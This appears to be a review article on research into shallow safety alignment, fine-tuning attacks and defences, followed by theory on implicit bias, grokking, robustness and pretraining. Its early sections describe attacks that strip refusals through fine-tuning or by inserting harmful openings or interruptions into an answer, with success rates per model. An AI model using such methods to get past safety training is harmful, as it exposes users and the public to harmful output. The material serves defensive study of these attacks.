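On Samsum, the warm-up provided nearly all of the protection, and the new loss without a warm-up provided almost none. Qi and colleagues' overall conclusion credits the new loss with most of the protection, which is true only for the harmful examples. The Samsum result supports their idea that harmless data do their damage in a few large early steps. It also means that a developer with clean data could use the warm-up alone and get most of the benefit without the drop in maths accuracy. These results don't show whether a warm-up would do as well on DirectHarm4, where maths data did far more damage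 in Lyu's template experiments.

A later comparison was less favourable to the new loss. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 maths problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. With the loss from Qi's team, the model reached only 55.95% accuracy on GSM8K, slightly below its starting accuracy, and gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests in HarmBench. With ordinary fine-tuning, it reached 81.65% accuracy and gave harmful answers to 94.5% of the requests. The settings may explain part of the failure, since Wang's team used LoRA and batches of only two examples, and they don't mention a warm-up in their description of the training.

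Their own method, PACT, constrains particular tokens instead of positions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's relative preferences among these tokens close to the original model's throughout the answer. This gave 80.89% accuracy and a 29.5% attack success rate in the same test. PACT also beat the older loss on safety in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B.

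The choice of tokens explains only part of this gain. In a step-by-step test on news classification, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens gave 69%, and weighting them by importance gave 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when the team also ran the original model without the user's request, so that harmful training requests had less influence on the target. The original model apparently provides a poor target for safe behaviour when its input includes a harmful conversation, which fits the finding that aligned models tend to continue harmful answers.

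### Why safety training might stay shallow

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive the shallowness of safety alignment from this tendency to continue. The first author is Bochen Lyu of the University of Southampton, not Kaifeng Lyu. The paper assumes that for any small ε, there is a position in an answer after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. This assumption covers both refusals and harmful answers.

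A language model first computes a score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect it. If C limits how strongly the scores respond to the parameters, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at these later positions is smaller than

C × √(2ε)

With ε = 0.01 this is about 0.14C. The model then learns little from the later tokens of a refusal, because it would have continued the refusal anyway, and most of the learning happens where the refusal starts. The theorem extends this from one step to any fixed number of sufficiently small steps. It covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.

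The theorem's weak point is its assumption of near-certainty. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the team measured average probabilities of only around 0.5 at later positions. They reasonably reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different words could fit, and treat the measurement as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which holds for any probabilities, so the theorem gives no information specific to later tokens. The bound also applies to each position separately. One of Llama's refusals ran to 325 tokens, and hundreds of small contributions could add up to a large one. The mechanism is plausible and agrees with the experiments on supplied openings, but the proof doesn't establish how strong it is in real models.

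*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) blames shallow safety training on the structure of the training loss more generally. In this account, early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, since models also learn things that appear late in an answer, such as the result of a long calculation.

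### Is depth the right target?

Bochen Lyu and colleagues argue that safety training should not aim for depth alone, because a model can turn harmful even after a long, sound refusal. Their attack interrupts a refusal with a short harmful passage, and it worked more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. They compared three ways of giving Llama 2-Chat further safety training on the 256 triplets from Qi's team. The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

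| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Refusal after a harmful interruption | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The first row is a control that the original experiment lacked. Extra training on ordinary refusals didn't help, so the gain from deeper training must come from the harmful openings themselves. In the second row, deeper training did better than the argument against it would lead you to expect. It cut the success of interruptions by more than half, although the model had never been trained on them.

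Training on interruptions worked better against interruptions than the older method did, and the team found the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It was no better than the older method against harmful openings in Llama 2-Chat, and it was clearly worse in Gemma. Each kind of training seems to protect best against the attack it resembles. Both attacks require control over the text of the model's answer. Anyone with a downloaded model has that control, but a company can refuse it to its customers.

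In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer harmful openings. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with the deeper training from Qi's team refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. The refusal rate of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4 fell below 25% after only 100 tokens. These figures may slightly understate the models' safety, because the team looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and could miss answers that became harmless in some other way.

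A fixed marker precedes each of a chat model's answers, and safety training has taught the model to refuse immediately after it. The team's remedy, which leaves the parameters unchanged, inserts this marker again during the answer, for example every 100 tokens, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch. If the model refuses there, the system stops the answer. This brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. It worked less well for models with weaker refusals, such as a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

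A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at the inserted marker to decide whether the answer is harmful. It caught nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. So the internal activity of these models contains usable information about harm deep into an answer, even while they continue writing it. Guo and colleagues propose a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing in fine-tuned models. But the classifier result doesn't show that safety training created this information, since a base model may well distinguish harmful from harmless text too.

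Another approach changes the order of the training examples. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in refusals and retrained them with direct preference optimisation on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. An example counted as easy if the model's answer already resembled the safe one more than the unsafe one. They trained the models in three stages, from easy to hard, and at each new stage measured a model's changes against its latest version instead of the original. Averaged over five attacks and the three models, the attack success rate was 20.9%, compared with 37.4% for standard training.

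They also measured depth by how far training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer, which shows the direction of the change. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. They describe this as deeper alignment, but the total reduction over the whole answer also roughly tripled, so the training had become stronger throughout the answer rather than shifting towards later tokens.

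The figure for standard training counts against the idea that such training is only a few tokens deep. A reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, even well into the answer. Yet attacks that supplied a harmful opening succeeded 34% to 60% of the time on these models. Training may have made the unsafe answers in the test data unlikely while leaving many other harmful ways to continue. If so, even a measurement that changes in the right direction can overstate how well a model will recover, and the attacks remain the more reliable test.

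## Theorems and pretraining studies on how models learn

A training algorithm's implicit bias towards some solutions over others may partly determine whether a model still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning on maths. Much of Kaifeng Lyu's theory is about this bias in networks far simpler than a chatbot. In several more recent papers, he and his co-authors study language model pretraining, relying mainly on measurements and using proofs to help explain them.

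### Which classifier gradient descent finds

Suppose a linear classifier has two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and labels a point x as positive if w·x is above zero. The training data are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), both positive. Weights in the directions (1, 1) and (3, 1) both classify the two points correctly, but they differ in margin, which is the lower of the two scores after the weights are divided by their length. The margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for (1, 1) and 1/√10, or about 0.32, for (3, 1), because the second classifier scores (0, 1) much lower.

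Training continues after both points are classified correctly. If the loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−w₂) and the weights are (3, 1), the gradient has size 0.05 for the first weight and 0.37 for the second. The second weight grows about seven times as fast, so the classifier turns towards the direction (1, 1). Earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges to the direction with the largest margin whenever some linear classifier fits the data.

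Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. Lyu wrote the paper with Jian Li, who advised him as an undergraduate. A network Φ with parameters θ is homogeneous of order L if, for every c > 0,

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L × Φ(θ; x)

Doubling all the parameters of a homogeneous network of order 3, for example, multiplies its output by eight and leaves every classification unchanged. Many standard networks have this property once they have no bias terms (constants added at each layer), and L is then the number of layers. With labels yₙ of +1 or −1, the normalised margin is

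min over n of yₙΦ(θ; xₙ) / ‖θ‖^L

The theorem assumes that the network is homogeneous and that the loss, like the usual classification losses, falls off exponentially as the scores rise. It also assumes that at some point in training the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The loss goes to zero, the parameters grow without limit, and the gap between the smoothed and true margins disappears.

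Any direction that the parameters settle into is that of a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of the problem of maximising the margin. A KKT point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum, which roughly means that no tiny change of direction would improve the margin at a steady rate. For a linear classifier, only the best direction satisfies these conditions, but a deep network's margin can have many peaks, and the lower ones satisfy them too. The word "Maximizes" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than what the theorem proves for deep networks.

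The proof requires a smooth network for ordinary gradient descent. It covers networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, only under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The experiments used small image classifiers on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. On MNIST, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a fixed learning rate, but about 0.0012 when Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell.

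Pretraining a language model doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The same text can continue in several ways, so no model can predict every next token correctly.

### A late change of solution

The bias can also change during training. In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does little better than chance on new examples until, much later, its test accuracy suddenly jumps. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) reproduced this with a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the possible sums. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, but test accuracy took about ten times as many.

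Their explanation needs large initial weights and a small amount of weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that steadily shrinks the parameters. If α is the scale of the initial weights, their size after time t is roughly α × e^(−λt). While this is large, a tiny change in the parameters' direction is enough to fit the data. The network then behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and it can fit the training set without finding the underlying pattern. Once the weights have shrunk to about 1, the direction has to change substantially, and training moves towards a solution with a large margin or a small norm. Setting α × e^(−λt) to 1 gives the time of the switch:

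t ≈ (1/λ) × ln α

The switch is provably sharp. For any small fraction c, in the limit of large α, the network still matches the linear model at 1 − c times this value, and its parameters pass close to a KKT point before 1 + c times this value. The proof requires smooth homogeneous networks whose initial output is zero, so it doesn't strictly cover the ReLU network in the addition experiment.

In one test, the team trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. With α = 10 and λ = 0.0001, the formula gives a time of about 23,000, or about 230,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The training loss reached its minimum after about ten steps, and the test loss dropped after about a million. The predicted time is too low by a factor of around four, which is reasonably close for a result about the limit of large α when α is only 10.

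The late solution isn't always better. On data designed to suit the early bias, a similar model reached 100% test accuracy and then fell to nearly 50% with further training, which the team call "misgrokking". Whether longer training helps therefore depends on how well each bias suits the data. The paper offers no method for avoiding the delay in grokking, and the team say other mechanisms may also cause grokking.

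### A robust classifier that training misses

The theorem closest to Lyu's safety work is about classifiers that do well on ordinary inputs but fail when someone deliberately changes an input slightly. Lyu lists the question of why neural networks lack this robustness as part of the foundations of AI safety.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network trained on data that fall into k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length √d. Each data point is a centre plus random noise, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes of similar size. Only the first layer is trained, starting from very small weights, and the labels give each point's class but not its cluster.

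They proved that gradient descent makes every neuron for the positive class point towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. The trained network classifies almost every ordinary point correctly, but changing the input by a length of about √(d/k) almost always makes it misclassify the point. Another network of the same general kind can withstand changes of order √d. With k = 100 clusters, that is roughly ten times as large, ignoring constant factors.

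When the two classes are equal in size, an attack on a point at one of the positive centres shows why averaging is fragile. The attacker subtracts 1/k of every positive centre and adds 1/k of every negative one. The averaging network sums its evidence over all the clusters, so these k small changes together are just enough to cancel its original score. Because the changes are at right angles to each other, their combined length is only √k × √d/k = √(d/k). The attack is therefore much shorter than the random noise in each data point, which has a length of about √d and which the network handles routinely. This example shows the gap between average and extreme performance that interests Lyu.

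When the team instead trained a network on finer labels, which name the cluster, and then combined its answers into the two classes, gradient descent matched each neuron to a single cluster centre. They proved that this classifier withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The finer labels don't guarantee this robustness by themselves, since the team also constructed a fragile network that fits them almost perfectly. The robustness also depends on the bias of gradient descent, which leads to a fragile solution when the labels are coarse.

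The proof assumes that the number of dimensions, d, is at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the team trained ResNet18, a standard image network, with either ten labels or two. They tested both versions on the same two-way task, and the ten-label version was more robust. These experiments support the practical advice but are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because finer labels could also help a deep network in other ways.

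In the margin paper, Lyu and Li noted that a larger normalised margin can guarantee more robustness, and they saw robustness improve with longer training. Later researchers proved that on clustered data like these, even networks at a KKT point of the margin problem can be fragile. Both findings can hold because the normalised margin gives only a minimum distance to the decision boundary, which can be small.

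Training a model to distinguish kinds of harm might make its refusals harder to defeat, since "harmful" and "harmless" are coarse labels that each cover many kinds of request. This idea still needs testing, because the theorem covers small changes to a list of numbers, whereas most attacks on chatbots change the wording of a request.

### Facts that a model fails to learn

A language model can fail to learn facts that appear many times in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. They counted a fact as memorised if the model completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with the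 exact answer.

With a fixed mixture, small models remembered almost nothing from the biographies, but accuracy rose quickly past 60% once models exceeded a certain size. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies scored near zero when they made up 30% of the data and about 80% when they made up 40%. The team also found such thresholds for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

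More training barely helped below the threshold. A 70-million-parameter model trained on a mixture with 20% biographies memorized almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and her co-authors explain this as competition for limited capacity. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 1 or the loss on web text by 0.3. If biographies are 20% of the data, using the unit for them lowers the total loss by 0.2, while using it for web text lowers the total by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so web text is the better use. At 25% biographies, the figures are 0.25 and 0.225, so biographies are the better use. Since all the biographies are equally common, they become worth learning at the same point. A larger model has already learned the more useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using further capacity there, and biographies become worth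 learning at a smaller share of the data.

The team proved this for an ideal learner that makes the best possible use of a fixed capacity. Such a learner stores none of the facts below one size, and all of them once it has enough extra capacity to hold them. If the loss on web text falls as a power of model size M, with exponent a, the minimum frequency at which a fact is worth learning is proportional to

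1 / M^(a+1)

In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152, while the predicted exponent was 1.283. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Real training may not use capacity ideally, so this rough agreement matters more than the proof.

The theory also suggests that discarding some of the biographies could help, because those that remain then appear more often. The team tested this on the 410-million-parameter model:

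| Share of biographies kept | Accuracy on biographies |
|---|---|
| 25% | 23.53% |
| 50% | 37.46% |
| 56.25% | 39.81% |
| 62.5% | near zero |

The model saw only a quarter of the biographies, so 23.53% is close to the highest score it could get. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries of the key facts increased the number learned by up to 20 times. According to the paper, thresholds may be harder to see in a real dataset as a whole, since its facts differ in frequency and difficulty, but thresholds should still apply to individual facts. A developer who tests a data source on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it is useless.

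### Learning rates and the order of the data

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, but trying out many schedules on a large model is too expensive. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, with Lyu among the authors, found a formula that predicts the loss at every step t from the schedule:

loss(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − B × Σₖ (ηₖ₋₁ − ηₖ) × [1 − (C × ηₖ^(−γ) × Sₖ(t) + 1)^(−β)]

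Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, Sₖ(t) is the sum of the learning rates from step k to step t, and S_W is the sum during the initial warm-up. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to training runs. The first two terms describe the progress that comes from the summed learning rates. The sum over k adds the benefit of each cut in the learning rate, which appears gradually over later steps.

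The team fitted the constants on two or three runs and then predicted runs with other schedules, some about three times as long. The average error was 0.0039 for a model with 25 million parameters, 0.0038 for one with 100 million and 0.0053 for one with 400 million. These errors are small, given that changing only the random seed altered the loss by about 0.001. The formula also worked for a model with one billion parameters. It fitted the published loss curve of a seven-billion-parameter model too, but fitting a known curve is an easier test than predicting a new one.

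The team minimised the predicted final loss to find a schedule, which holds the learning rate steady and then lowers it almost to zero. Its loss was more than 0.02 lower than that of the widely used cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve. This difference means about 2% more probability for a typical next token. Scores also improved on five of six benchmarks. The theorem gives a similar formula only for a simple bowl-shaped loss with random noise. In that formula, the benefit of cutting the learning rate doesn't depend on the new rate, whereas in the fitted formula it does. The law for language models is therefore based on measurements rather than proved, and the team found that it became less accurate at high learning rates and in long runs.

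A learning rate schedule that suits randomly ordered data can be a poor choice when the best data come last, because a low rate at the end limits what the model can learn from them. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues, again including Lyu, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. Sorting the data from low to high quality clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant, but most of the advantage disappeared under the usual decaying schedules.

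To fix this, they lowered the learning rate only to around a third of its peak and averaged the parameters from the last few saved versions of the model. Averaging reduces noise, which is the main reason for lowering the rate. Together with the sorted data, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over random order with a standard schedule.

This seems to contradict *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025), which found that lowering the learning rate all the way to zero consistently gave the best results. Lyu's earlier paper also favoured a rate close to zero. But the multi-power law describes training on a steady stream of similar data, where late examples are no more valuable than early ones, and Luo and his co-authors changed that condition.

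Other studies support the idea that data order and learning rate interact. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), using more curated data in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested inserting the same high-quality data at different stages of training and found that the best place could be well before the end.

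The learning rate schedule may also matter for later fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that models with one and eight billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning when the learning rate stayed constant in pretraining. It would be useful to know whether such models also keep their refusals better, since a model that learns more readily from new data might also lose them more readily.

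### Forgetting in models that read images

Lyu returned to fine-tuning in 2026 with *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Lyu), which studied models that answer questions about images. The paper separated tests by whether their images and their text were each similar in kind to the fine-tuning data, which gave four combinations.

With unfamiliar images, either a low learning rate or a limit on the number of trainable parameters was enough to prevent the model from losing its earlier abilities. An earlier version, *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, states that it proposes no new method. *Model-Dowser* is less optimistic. It reports that existing remedies either fail when fine-tuning reaches deeper layers of the language component or become impractical for larger models, and it proposes a specialised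 method that scores the importance of each parameter. The two papers may disagree partly because they fine-tune different parts of the model.

Li and Zhang's team found a different kind of forgetting when the images were familiar but the text was not. This looks somewhat like the template effect in Lyu's safety experiments, where fine-tuning on harmless data did the most damage when the model was tested with the same template used in training. A familiar image might lead the model to behave as it did in fine-tuning, even when the question calls for something else. The team tested visual question answering rather than refusals, but the same four-way test would work for safety if harmful requests replaced the unfamiliar questions.
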